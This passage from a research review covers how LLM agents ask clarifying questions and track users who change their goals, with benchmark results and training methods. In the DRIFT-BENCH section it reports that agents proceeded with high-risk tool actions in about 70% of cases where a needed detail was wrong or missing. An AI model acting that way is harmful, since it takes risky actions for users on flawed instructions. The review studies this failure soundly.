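| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% → 72% |

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points by asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked many more. Pu and colleagues divide the gain by the number of questions, which gives 0.07 points per question for GPT-5.2 and 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 did best without help, but it rarely asked questions and gained nothing. GPT-5.2, which asked often, finished 12 points above it. Sonnet 4.5 probably asked too few questions on that benchmark.

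Some of these differences are smaller than they seem. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average score for partial progress was 7.0 points higher when it had access to the user, so gains of that size can appear without any questions. Opus 4.5 scored 78% on MCP-Atlas, compared with 100% on the complete requests, but Pu and colleagues had kept only tasks that it solved at least once in three tries. It would probably miss some of the complete tasks if they ran them again. However, pass@3 gives credit for a lucky guess, so it may understate how much a user's reply helps when the agent has only one attempt.

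In a separate experiment, Pu and colleagues varied how disruptive a question would seem. They told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, was working but available, or was a busy executive it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions | Gain in partial progress (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
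| Nothing extra | 186 | 23.3 |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Gain per question was highest for the executive and for the original prompt, at 0.13. But an average over all questions doesn't show whether the last few were worth asking. With the original prompt, the agent asked 62 more questions than with the executive and gained 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per extra question. With the user who was waiting, it asked another 80 and gained only 2.3 more points, or about 0.03 per extra question. Whether those 80 were worth asking depends on the value of the user's time, which Pu and colleagues leave for future work. The agent did respond sensibly to the importance of the missing fact and the user's availability. It made 0.99 calls to the user per run when the missing fact was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was busy.

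An LLM judge also labelled the questions. Among runs that contained a question, it found over-asking in 38% of those from GPT-5.2 and under-asking in 31% of those from Gemini 3 Flash. These figures exclude runs in which the agent never asked a question, so they miss the most obvious cases of under-asking.

### Asking before a risky action

A question can be useless if the agent asks it after deleting a file. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of questions in *DRIFT-BENCH* by introducing faults into requests that agents could normally carry out. They obscured the goal, added a false assumption, removed or corrupted a detail the action needs, or made the wording unclear. Each model then worked on the original request, the faulty request without being able to ask questions, and the faulty request with a simulated user it could ask.

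The safe action rate covers tasks that involve high-risk tools. An agent passes if it makes an effective clarification request before its first high-risk action, or if it takes no high-risk action. An agent that did nothing would score 100%, so the rate means little without the success rate. On operating-system and database tasks, agents acted safely nearly 60% of the time when the goal was unclear, but only about 29% of the time when the task contained false assumptions or faulty details. Agents therefore went ahead in about 70% of the cases where a necessary detail was missing or wrong, although by the calculation above a question is worth the most in these cases.

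Models did better on these tasks when they could ask questions. When the fault was in a detail, six of the seven models gained between 11.5 and 22.6 points. The seventh, GPT-5.2, has two different scores for the condition without questions, 46.3% and 22.0%, so its gain is hard to interpret. Success also depended on who was answering, averaging 56.6% with simulated users who avoided giving details and over 67% with rational or spontaneous ones.

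In tasks that used web services, agents did worse when they could ask questions. Their success on unclearly worded requests fell by 25.1 points on average. Bao and colleagues give two reasons from the transcripts. Some agents stopped producing correctly formatted tool calls once they had switched to conversation, and others mistook a technical error for an ambiguity and gave up. Asking can therefore disrupt the agent's own work as well as take up the user's time. The size of the drop is uncertain because the scores on these tasks are odd. Qwen3, for instance, did better on the unclearly worded requests (75.3%) than on the originals (68.6%).

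### Rewarding informative questions

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that telling a model when to ask, the simplest remedy for badly timed questions, was not enough. The paper tested three prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, using questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. The model never asked for clarification when told to answer directly, and always asked when given a template that put a question first. When it could choose, it asked for clarification on 32.9% of the ambiguous queries and 41.0% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

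The prompted model's questions could also be vague. In one case, the simulated user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model replied, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. A better question would have been which year the user meant.

This is limited evidence against prompting in general. The template requires a question every time, so the 100% rate is built in, and the rest of the evidence comes from one small model. In LHAW, adding a sentence or two about the user changed Sonnet 4.5's rate of asking questions by a factor of two.

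Li, Wu and Meng's alternative, CIGAsk, trains the model with a reward for each question that depends on how informative the reply was:

$$IG_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{history with the reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{history without it})$$

$P_{\text{ref}}(y^*)$ is the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer $y^*$. If the user's reply to the model's question raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the user just repeats the request, the gain is close to zero. The gain rewards good questions but provides no signal when the model doesn't ask, so a second reward covers timing. This reward is 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, −0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one, and 0 for answering a clear query directly.

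After training, the model asked about 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 for overlap with the correct ones (F1, from 0 to 1), compared with 0.481 for the prompt that let it choose whether to ask. When trained without the timing reward, the model asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous queries. Without the information reward, it still asked about 76.3%, but its answers after a question were worse (0.700 against 0.768).

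The trained model asked needless questions on 26% of clear queries. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same mix, around three in five of the model's questions were about queries that were already clear. Whether that is too many depends on how much a question burdens the user.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, apply a similar reward to τ-bench. They train a small separate model that watches the agent work and decides whether to put a question to the user. Its reward is the rise, per token, in the log-probability of the user's true goal:

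$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big]$$

$G^*$ is the goal, written in $L$ tokens, $x$ is the conversation so far, and $Q$ and $A$ are the question and the answer. Not asking scores zero, and a question whose answer only distracts scores below zero. Deng and colleagues also had to make the simulated user stricter, because a model can get the reward with generic questions if the user reveals the goal in response to any question.

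Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained model in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was 23.0%. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues forced more questions, and success peaked at an intermediate number before levelling off or falling. These effects are modest, and the airline half of the test has only 50 tasks, so a single task changes the success rate on that half by two percentage points.

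The two projects differ on which model should do the scoring. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training and report steady improvement. Li, Wu and Meng got an F1 score of 0.795 when a fixed copy did the scoring, but only 0.607 when the model being trained did. They suspect that the reward drifts as the model changes. The projects' tasks and training set-ups also differ, so it isn't clear how general the problem is.

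Information gain also doesn't account for the stakes. In the "next Friday" example, a clear reply removes about 0.88 bits of uncertainty whether the assistant is buying a ticket or listing fares. But the reply is worth 0.6 before the purchase and 0.15 before the listing. Training a model only to ask informative questions therefore doesn't reward it for being more careful with the ticket. Both formulas also require the correct answer, which is available in a test but not in real use.

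### How often people and deployed agents ask

People following instructions often don't ask for clarification. *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2023) examined 9,993 games in which one player described a picture and another, who couldn't see it, tried to reproduce it. In 59% of the games, the second player never asked for an instruction to be clarified. Such requests made up 11.4% of the second player's messages across all games, and 24.4% in the games that had any. Madureira and Schlangen assume that players try to keep their joint effort low, so a describer may leave out a detail if answering a question about it is less work than spelling everything out.

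How often people ask for clarification varies with the setting and the definition. For a set of Minecraft building dialogues, Madureira and Schlangen cite two annotation projects that found rates of 26.4% and 18.6%. Ivanova and colleagues cite a figure of about 4% for spontaneous conversation. A low rate could mean that instructions were clear, that players guessed well, or that they didn't bother to ask.

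For deployed agents, the largest source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. Both rates rise with complexity, and Claude Code's rises faster, according to a chart caption reproduced by MarketNews, which gives a sample of 500,000 sessions. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, vague requests explain only 13% of the agent's stops, compared with 35% for offering a choice between approaches and 21% for gathering diagnostic information.

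We can't tell from these rates whether Claude Code asked at the right times, because nobody knows how many of its questions were needed or how often it should have stopped and didn't. User interruptions aren't a human baseline either, since a user who interrupts is supervising the work, and a person doing the agent's job might ask more or less often. Comparing the drawing game with LHAW has the same problem. People asked at least once in 41% of games and GPT-5.2 in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs, but Pu and colleagues had deliberately removed information from every LHAW request. None of these studies gave people and models the same incomplete requests, with the same user to answer and the same consequences for interrupting, so the rates can't show whether people or models ask more sensibly.

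## Do models follow a user who changes the goal during a conversation?

Even after answering every question, the traveller may change their mind. To follow the change, the assistant has to combine details that arrive in separate messages, and it has to stop acting on the ones the traveller has withdrawn. A low score could come from trouble with either, so a test needs to separate them. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) draws the line with a simple rule. Let $S_{\text{pre}}$ be the requirements in force before the user's message and $S_{\text{post}}$ those in force after it. The user's intent has drifted if and only if

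$$S_{\text{pre}} \nsubseteq S_{\text{post}},$$

which means that at least one earlier requirement has gone. If the traveller adds "no overnight flights" to a trip to Lisbon, all the earlier requirements survive, so the intent hasn't drifted. If they change Lisbon to Porto, one of them disappears.

### Details that arrive one at a time

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a user only adds details. They split complete tasks into pieces called shards. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one detail per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting would get three hours, but the correct answer is five.

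Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries. The models lost an average of 39% of their score when the task came in pieces over several messages. When all the pieces came as a list in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording did little harm.

The models also became much less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Good runs scored 16% lower in split conversations, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. They attribute this partly to models proposing a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying on that answer when new details arrive. The conversation then contains an outdated answer even though the user hasn't changed anything.

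### Working backwards from a known answer

Every change of goal changes the right answer, and writing and checking a new answer for each conversation takes a lot of work. Tack and colleagues avoid this by taking a benchmark task with a known answer and making it the user's final goal. A language model then invents earlier goals that could have led to it, and the benchmark's original grader scores the final result.

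The user reaches the final task through three kinds of step. In a reveal, for example, a user who asked for a restaurant in New York adds that they are vegan. In a revision, they change New York to Brooklyn. In a switch, they go from finding a restaurant to booking a table. The method creates a revision by replacing one value in the original task with a plausible wrong one, which the user later corrects. It creates a switch by writing a related earlier task, which it rejects if the extra details would change the final answer.

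The main experiment uses each kind of step twice, for six changes over at most seven messages. These are the accuracies of five of the nine models, first in a single message and then after the changes.

| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | BIRD-SQL (database queries) | BrowseComp+ (search) | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
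| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% → 82.0% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

The maths result is the most reliable, because it is based on 200 problems and all nine models lost between 16 and 22 points. The SWE-bench Verified result is based on only 50 tasks, so GPT-5.5's drop from 86% to 80% is a difference of three tasks.

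Most of the loss in maths comes from switches. GPT-5.5 solved 97.0% of the problems with two revisions and nothing else, 96.0% with two reveals, and 87.5% with two switches. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 after each message what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches. So these models usually respond correctly to a corrected number, but make more mistakes when the user moves to another task and keeps part of the old one.

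More goal changes lowered GPT-5.1's maths score, but a longer conversation alone did not. The model scored 87.0% when the user changed the goal three times in four messages. It scored 87.5% when Tack and colleagues stretched the same conversations to seven messages by repeating earlier messages, and 82.0% when the user changed the goal six times in seven messages.

*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark with conversations of up to 50 turns, also suggests that replacing a requirement can be easier for a model than adding one. Accuracy fell when the user added constraints and rose sharply when new constraints replaced old ones. A replacement leaves the model with no more to satisfy than before. In Tack and colleagues' test, revisions may also look easier than they are because the user always restores the value from the published benchmark, which a model could have seen in training.

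### Three scores of zero

GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 solved none of the 50 SWE-bench tasks after the changes, although they had solved 72%, 84% and 56% respectively when each task was given in a single message. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their 100 tool calls per message and timed out. Fewer than 4 of every 100 calls ran or edited code, and the rest looked through files. The zero scores therefore don't establish that these models can't follow a changing request.

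Kimi K2.6 scored 72% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 76%, but both were allowed 200 calls per message because they tended to hit the limit. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 did not have the same allowance, so we can't compare the five models fairly.

GPT-5.1's scores also suggest that its runs failed before the goal could affect the result. It solved 62% of the tasks with revisions alone and 50% with reveals alone, but none in any version with a switch. An agent that sometimes misunderstood the new task would probably still get a few right.

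The call limit doesn't fully excuse GPT-5.1's score of zero. It applied to each message, so a seven-message conversation allowed up to 700 calls, compared with 100 for the single-message version. GPT-5.5 had the standard limit and still scored 80%. Using all its calls on exploration is a real weakness in an agent that has to change tasks. Running GPT-5.1 again with 200 calls would show how much of the zero the limit explains.

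### Withdrawn requirements that affect the grade

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, designed the IntentFlux benchmark so that following a stale requirement affects the grade. It updates the user's request much as *Trip+* does, by adding, deleting or replacing requirements. Some stale requirements are values that the user later replaces, such as the choice of programming language. Others are decoys, extra requirements that the user later withdraws. Zhang and colleagues keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. For example, they would discard a request for a hotel with a pool if every suitable hotel had one, because an assistant that still followed the withdrawn request would pass anyway.

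The researchers ran eight models on 125 tasks covering code, maths, database queries, tool calls, summaries and table captions. Harder conversations are longer and contain more replaced and withdrawn requirements. On a larger set of tasks used to calibrate the difficulty levels, the average length rose from 13.2 turns in easy conversations to 37.1 in hard ones. The table gives the share of tasks with full marks. The last column shows how much that share drops between a single message and a hard conversation, with a 95% confidence interval.

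| Model | Final request in one message | Easy | Hard | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 44.8 (36.0–53.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% | 40.8 (30.4–51.2) |
| HY3 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 20.0% | 39.2 (30.4–48.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 36.8% | 20.0% | 38.4 (29.6–47.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 22.4% | 38.4 (30.4–47.2) |
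| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 26.4% | 36.8 (28.0–45.6) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2% | 28.8% | 23.2% | 36.0 (28.0–44.8) |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6% | 36.8% | 23.2% | 34.4 (26.4–43.2) |

Every interval lies far above zero, so all eight models clearly do worse. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models by size of loss. The single-message scores also look lower than they should because the 125 tasks include 42 captions and summaries, on which Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks in either condition. On the other 83 tasks, its right answers fell from 79 to 33.

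Zhang and colleagues tested whether length alone could explain the loss by writing control conversations with as many turns as the conversations with changes. The controls state the final requirements in the first message and then keep confirming that nothing has changed. Qwen3.5-122B's mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 with changes. Extra turns therefore lowered its score by 0.044, and the remaining drop of 0.265 has some other cause.

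Changes of mind account for only part of that 0.265. In the control, the model gets all the requirements at once, while in the other conversations it also has to collect them piece by piece, which alone lowered scores in Laban and colleagues' experiment. The results also differ by kind of task. On the maths problems, the model scored 0.952 with a single message and 0.667 both in the control and with changes, so the changes did not lower the score further. On one of the two sets of coding tasks, the model had a perfect score in the control and 0.4 with changes, but that set has only ten tasks.

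A failure in IntentFlux doesn't prove that the model held on to an old request. Zhang and colleagues read through the runs and found that agents often correctly left out what the user had deleted. In tool-calling tasks, a common error was putting the new value in the wrong slot, as if a user had changed the destination to Porto and the assistant had entered Porto as the departure city.

### A change the user rejects

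A cleaner test needs the same task with and without a change. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* provides one in its benchmark, Intent-Eval, which has 414 tasks in maths, code, database queries and tool calls. One task concerns a chef who buys 4 bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds and a pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends $300. The user reveals these facts one message at a time, and after the number of bags the conversation can take four courses:

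- It continues normally.
- The user asks two clarifying questions, such as how the number of bags enters the calculation. The answer remains $300.
- The user suggests that the chef bought 2 bags and then accepts the change. The answer becomes $150.
- The user makes the same suggestion and then tells the model to ignore it. The answer remains $300.

Single-message versions of the tasks serve as controls. Averaged over eight models, accuracy was as follows.

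| Condition | Everything in one message | Spread over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, no interruption | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Clarifying questions | – | 51.0% |
| Change proposed and accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Change proposed and rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |

The rejected change is the most informative case because the user ends up wanting what they wanted before. The calculation is no harder and the right answer is the same, so a model that ignored the suggestion would do as well as it did without it. After an accepted change, a model could fail because it missed the change, or succeed by always using the latest number. Always using the latest number would make it fail when the user rejects the change, so the two conditions together show whether the model acts on the user's decision.

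GPT-5.6 Luna made this mistake in a problem about two people who each complete 20 tasks. One earns $0.80 per task and the other $0.50, so their earnings differ by $6. The user suggested changing $0.80 to $0.90 and then rejected the change, but the model used $0.90 and answered $8. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake when a user raised a car payment from 20% to 21% of a salary and confirmed the change, but the model still used 20%.

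*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* also examines the tasks that models solved in the normal conversation but failed after a rejection. The rejected content appeared in 446 of these 748 wrong responses (59.6%). After an accepted change, the replaced requirement appeared in 201 of 649 wrong responses (31.0%). These counts include mentions in explanations and code comments, so they don't prove that the rejected content or replaced requirement caused the error.

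The rejection itself has a fairly small effect. Accuracy is 44.4 points lower in the conversation with a rejected change than with the single message. Spreading the task over several messages accounts for 36.3 of those points, or about four-fifths. Two clarifying questions that change nothing account for another 4.4, which leaves 3.6 for the rejected proposal. The effect grows when the user keeps reconsidering. In a follow-up with four of the models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 for four rounds of clarification.

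Some results don't fit the idea that models confuse requirements the user mentioned with those in force. On code, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88% in the normal conversation, 81% after a rejected change, and 58% after the clarifying questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99%, 94% and 68%. The questions contained no competing requirement, so something else must have caused the low scores after them.

Part of the 36.3-point loss could come from how the test delivers or scores these conversations. On database queries, five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks in the normal conversation, although they solved between 93% and 99% in a single message. The five models come from four different developers, so one would expect their scores to vary more. The simulated user is probably not the cause, because a manual check found that 98.6% of its messages conveyed their piece of the task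 properly. One of the five, Gemma 4, later reached 64% with training, so the test doesn't prevent higher scores.

Spreading details over a conversation lowers scores less in other tests. Tack and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 lost three points on maths and four on database queries after two reveals. They held back fewer details than Intent-Eval and used different models and database tasks. The 36-point loss therefore applies to Intent-Eval's conversations, and a user who adds one or two details may see a much smaller effect.

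### Telling the model what still applies

Restating the current request recovers only part of the performance that models lose over a conversation, which suggests that losing track of the request is not the only cause. When Laban and colleagues had the user repeat every detail at the end, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 for a single message. When Tack and colleagues restated the correct current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with two switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message.

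A real user won't repeat every requirement, so Zhang and colleagues built StateForge, a program that does this for them. After each message, a second model updates a list of active requirements, removing whatever the user has withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it, such as the choice of a hotel near the Lisbon conference venue. StateForge then inserts the list into the main model's input, just before the user's latest message.

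| What Qwen3.5-122B received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.367 |
| A rolling summary of the conversation | 0.354 |
| A compacted version of the conversation | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the true list | 0.549 |
| The final request in one message | 0.778 |

These scores come from medium-difficulty conversations, so they can't be combined with the 0.469 from the comparison of conversation lengths, which tested the same model on different conversations. Within the table, StateForge adds 0.100 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.171). Summaries and compaction did little, perhaps because a shorter history can still contain both Lisbon and Porto.

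Even when the model is given the true list, which states exactly what the user wants, it scores 0.229 below the single-message condition, more than half of the original gap of 0.411. Working out the current request is therefore only part of the difficulty. The rest comes from acting on that request with the old conversation still in its context.

It's also unclear whether the reminder needs to be a list. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with two simpler recaps that used as many model calls and tokens. StateForge scored 0.428 and the better recap scored 0.441, a difference well within the margin of error. The evidence supports reminding the model of the current request, but it doesn't favour one format.

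If the old conversation is the problem, another remedy is to remove it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tries this on Laban and colleagues' tasks. A separate model writes out the task from the user's messages alone and checks the assistant's earlier work against it. The assistant then starts again from the written task and whatever work passed the check. On coding tasks chosen for their difficulty, this raised accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4%. But when the separate model was also given the assistant's replies, accuracy on two of three kinds of task was lower than with no intervention. Instructing it to ignore the replies didn't close the gap. Apparently, the assistant's earlier mistakes mislead even a model that is meant to correct them.

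The effect can be very large in long conversations. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models answered questions over 100 turns. Even when the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was between 0.10 and 0.14 when models were given the full history, and between 0.82 and 0.86 when they were given a verified summary of the current state.

However, an agent with tools needs a record of what it has done. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* also tested a crude version of this remedy, deleting all the assistant's messages. On a customer-service benchmark, success fell to 0% for every model, because the results of tool calls existed only in those messages. If a travel assistant's messages were all deleted when the user said "make it Porto", it would lose the record of the room it had on hold in Lisbon.

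### Training on the current request

Models do well when the whole task is in one message, and *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses this to train them on tasks given in pieces. The method first trains a model to wait or ask when details are missing. It then gives one copy the whole task in a single message, gives another the same task in pieces, and trains the second to match the first. In five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this closed 75% to 100% of the gap between the two formats on maths problems. The simulated user never takes anything back, so the method doesn't address stale requirements.

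*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* extends the idea to changes of mind with a method called Intent-OPSD. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, sees whichever complete task matches the user's decision. If the user rejects 2 bags of onions, the teacher sees the version with 4, and if the user accepts, it sees the version with 2. The student sees the whole conversation and writes an answer $\hat{y}$. Training then reduces

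$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_t^{S},\, p_t^{T}\big)$$

Here $p_t^{S}$ and $p_t^{T}$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token at position $t$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they match. The table gives average accuracy for four fairly small models across the four kinds of task. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the models to reproduce the teacher's correct answers.

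| Condition | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued normally | 46.1% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Clarifying questions | 42.7% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Change accepted | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
| Change rejected | 31.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Average | 40.3% | 47.4% | 51.1% |

The average gain of 10.8 points is substantial, but the method helps least when the user rejects a change. Before training, the models scored 14.6 points lower with a rejected change than in the normal conversation. After training, the gap was 20.9 points. Qwen3-8B's score on maths problems with a rejected change fell from 37.9% to 23.3%. The training seems to have mainly taught the models to assemble a task from pieces, and to have done less to stop them using a value the user had rejected.

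Other kinds of training have also raised scores. Tack and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on maths conversations with changing requests, rewarding only a correct final answer. Its accuracy on such conversations rose from 64% to 76%, and it did no worse on single messages. Zhang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to update the list of requirements in its own reasoning. Its score rose from 0.296 to 0.461 in conversations with changes but fell from 0.745 to 0.718 in those without. Neither group reported separate results for rejected changes, so their experiments don't show whether the training would help in those cases.

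### No comparison with people

None of the three benchmarks measured how well people do the tasks. Human annotators checked the replaced values and decoys in IntentFlux, and people reviewed the proposed changes and simulated messages in Intent-Eval. We therefore don't know how often someone who hears "2 bags" and then "ignore that revision" would use the wrong number. People could plausibly make the same mistake, especially as some of the conversations are odd, such as when a user proposes a change to how many onions a chef has already bought.

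The simulated users are also unusually clear. They announce a correction with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that", and then give the new value. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) points out that a real user may change what they want and mention only part of the change unless asked. An agent that tracks every message perfectly will then still be working from an outdated request. All three benchmarks also score only the final result, so a model that recovers immediately after a change gets the same score as one that recovers late but still reaches the right result.

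## How is the speed of recovery after a change measured?

When the traveller says "make it Porto", one assistant may search for flights there in its next turn, while another keeps working on Lisbon for ten more turns. If both eventually book the right trip, neither the final grade nor pass^k shows the difference. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures how many turns an agent needs to recover.

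### Three times after each change

AgentChangeBench has 315 customer-service tasks in banking, air travel and retail. Most list several goals in order, and a simulated customer moves from one to the next. In one banking task, the customer wants to unlock a card and then dispute a charge. After the conversation, a language model reads the transcript and records when the agent first acknowledged the new goal, when it first called a relevant tool, and when it achieved the goal. It measures all three times from the turn in which the customer introduced the goal.

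An example from Rana and colleagues also fits the trip. The traveller says "make it Porto" at turn 10. The assistant acknowledges the change at turn 12, searches for flights to Porto at turn 13 and completes the booking at turn 15. The three times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

Recording the times separately helps locate a delay. Times of 1, 8 and 9 suggest that the assistant acknowledged the change to Porto but kept working on Lisbon. Times of 1, 2 and 9 suggest that it switched to Porto quickly but was slow to finish the booking. The completion time also depends on how much work the new goal requires, so comparisons between agents are fair only if they face the same changes.

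Rana and colleagues also report a recovery rate. They count a change as recovered if the agent acknowledged it and didn't hand the customer over to a human, whether or not the agent achieved the new goal. On the newly written airline tasks, two models ranked in one order by recovery rate and in the opposite order by task score.

| Model | Changes | Recovered | Handed over | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
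| GPT-4o | 90 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 101 | 79.2% | 19.8% | 69.9% |

The task score gives partial credit for taking the right actions (45%), behaving as required (30%) and telling the customer the necessary information (25%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet handed over more customers but scored higher on all three parts.

The recovered and handed-over shares add up to at least 99% in both rows, and to at least 96% in every reported result for the three main models, which include Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly every change without a hand-over therefore counted as recovered, so the rate is a poor measure of how well the agent adapted. A hand-over can also be the right decision. In one published conversation, a customer asks GPT-4o about limits on wire transfers. None of its tools provides them, so it passes the customer to a person, and under the definition the change can't count as recovered.

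The changes are also fairly easy to handle. The simulated customer may move on, for example, after a helpful step or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. By then the agent may have finished the earlier request, so it has no old plan to abandon. In the published conversation, the customer even mentions both the card and the dispute in the first message. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these 2025 results, so the results are more useful for judging the measure than for judging today's agents.

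An assistant can acknowledge a change, or make one relevant tool call, before it has fully recovered. If the user's destination changes from Lisbon to Porto, the assistant might search for a flight to Porto and then look for a hotel in Lisbon. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) proposes a stricter measure of recovery: the number of relevant interactions an agent needs before its behaviour becomes correct and stays correct.

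### Recoveries that never happen

If an agent never acknowledges a change, Rana and colleagues set that time to infinity. One such case makes the average infinite, so anyone who wants an average has to leave it out or put a number in its place. Leaving it out favours agents that recover quickly or not at all. Here are two assistants that each face five changes:

| Assistant | Turns to recover | Mean over recovered cases | Recovery rate |
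|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but unreliable | 1, 2, 2, never, never | 1.7 | 60% |
| Slow but reliable | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 100% |

The first assistant has the better mean, but the second has the better recovery rate. Median recovery time can also hide differences between real agents. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines how agents recover from their own errors. On a shared set of tasks, every model's median recovery took two steps, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7's.

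A fuller report gives the share of changes from which the agent has recovered by each turn:

$$R(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[T_i \le k]$$

Here $N$ is the number of changes, $T_i$ is the number of turns the agent took to recover from change $i$, and the bracket is 1 if that number is at most $k$ and 0 otherwise. A change from which the agent does not recover counts toward $N$ but adds nothing to the sum.

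| Assistant | By turn 1 | By turn 2 | By turn 3 | By turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but unreliable | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Slow but reliable | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The fast assistant is better if the traveller will wait only two turns, and the slow one is better if the traveller will wait three. Some tests limit how long the user will wait. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, each question uses up some of a simulated user's patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. When the patience runs out, the agent has to act on what it already knows.

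Researchers who want a single number can count each missing recovery as taking $H$ turns, where $H$ is the length of the observation period. The fast assistant's average is then $(1 + 2 + 2 + 2H)/5 = 1 + 0.4H$, while the slow one's stays at 3. The two are equal when $H$ is 5. With an observation period of ten turns, the averages are 5 and 3, so the slow assistant scores better. This kind of average, called a restricted mean, is hard to interpret without $H$. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same method, with a limit of 20 steps, to measure how long agents wait before ending an episode.

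*When Tools Fail* (2026) accounts for runs that never recover by giving each run a recovery cost, from 0 for the most efficient recovery to 1 for outright failure. It reports the average cost beside the recovery rate. The recovery rate is necessary because an average cost of 0.5 could mean that every run recovered inefficiently, or that half recovered perfectly and half never recovered.

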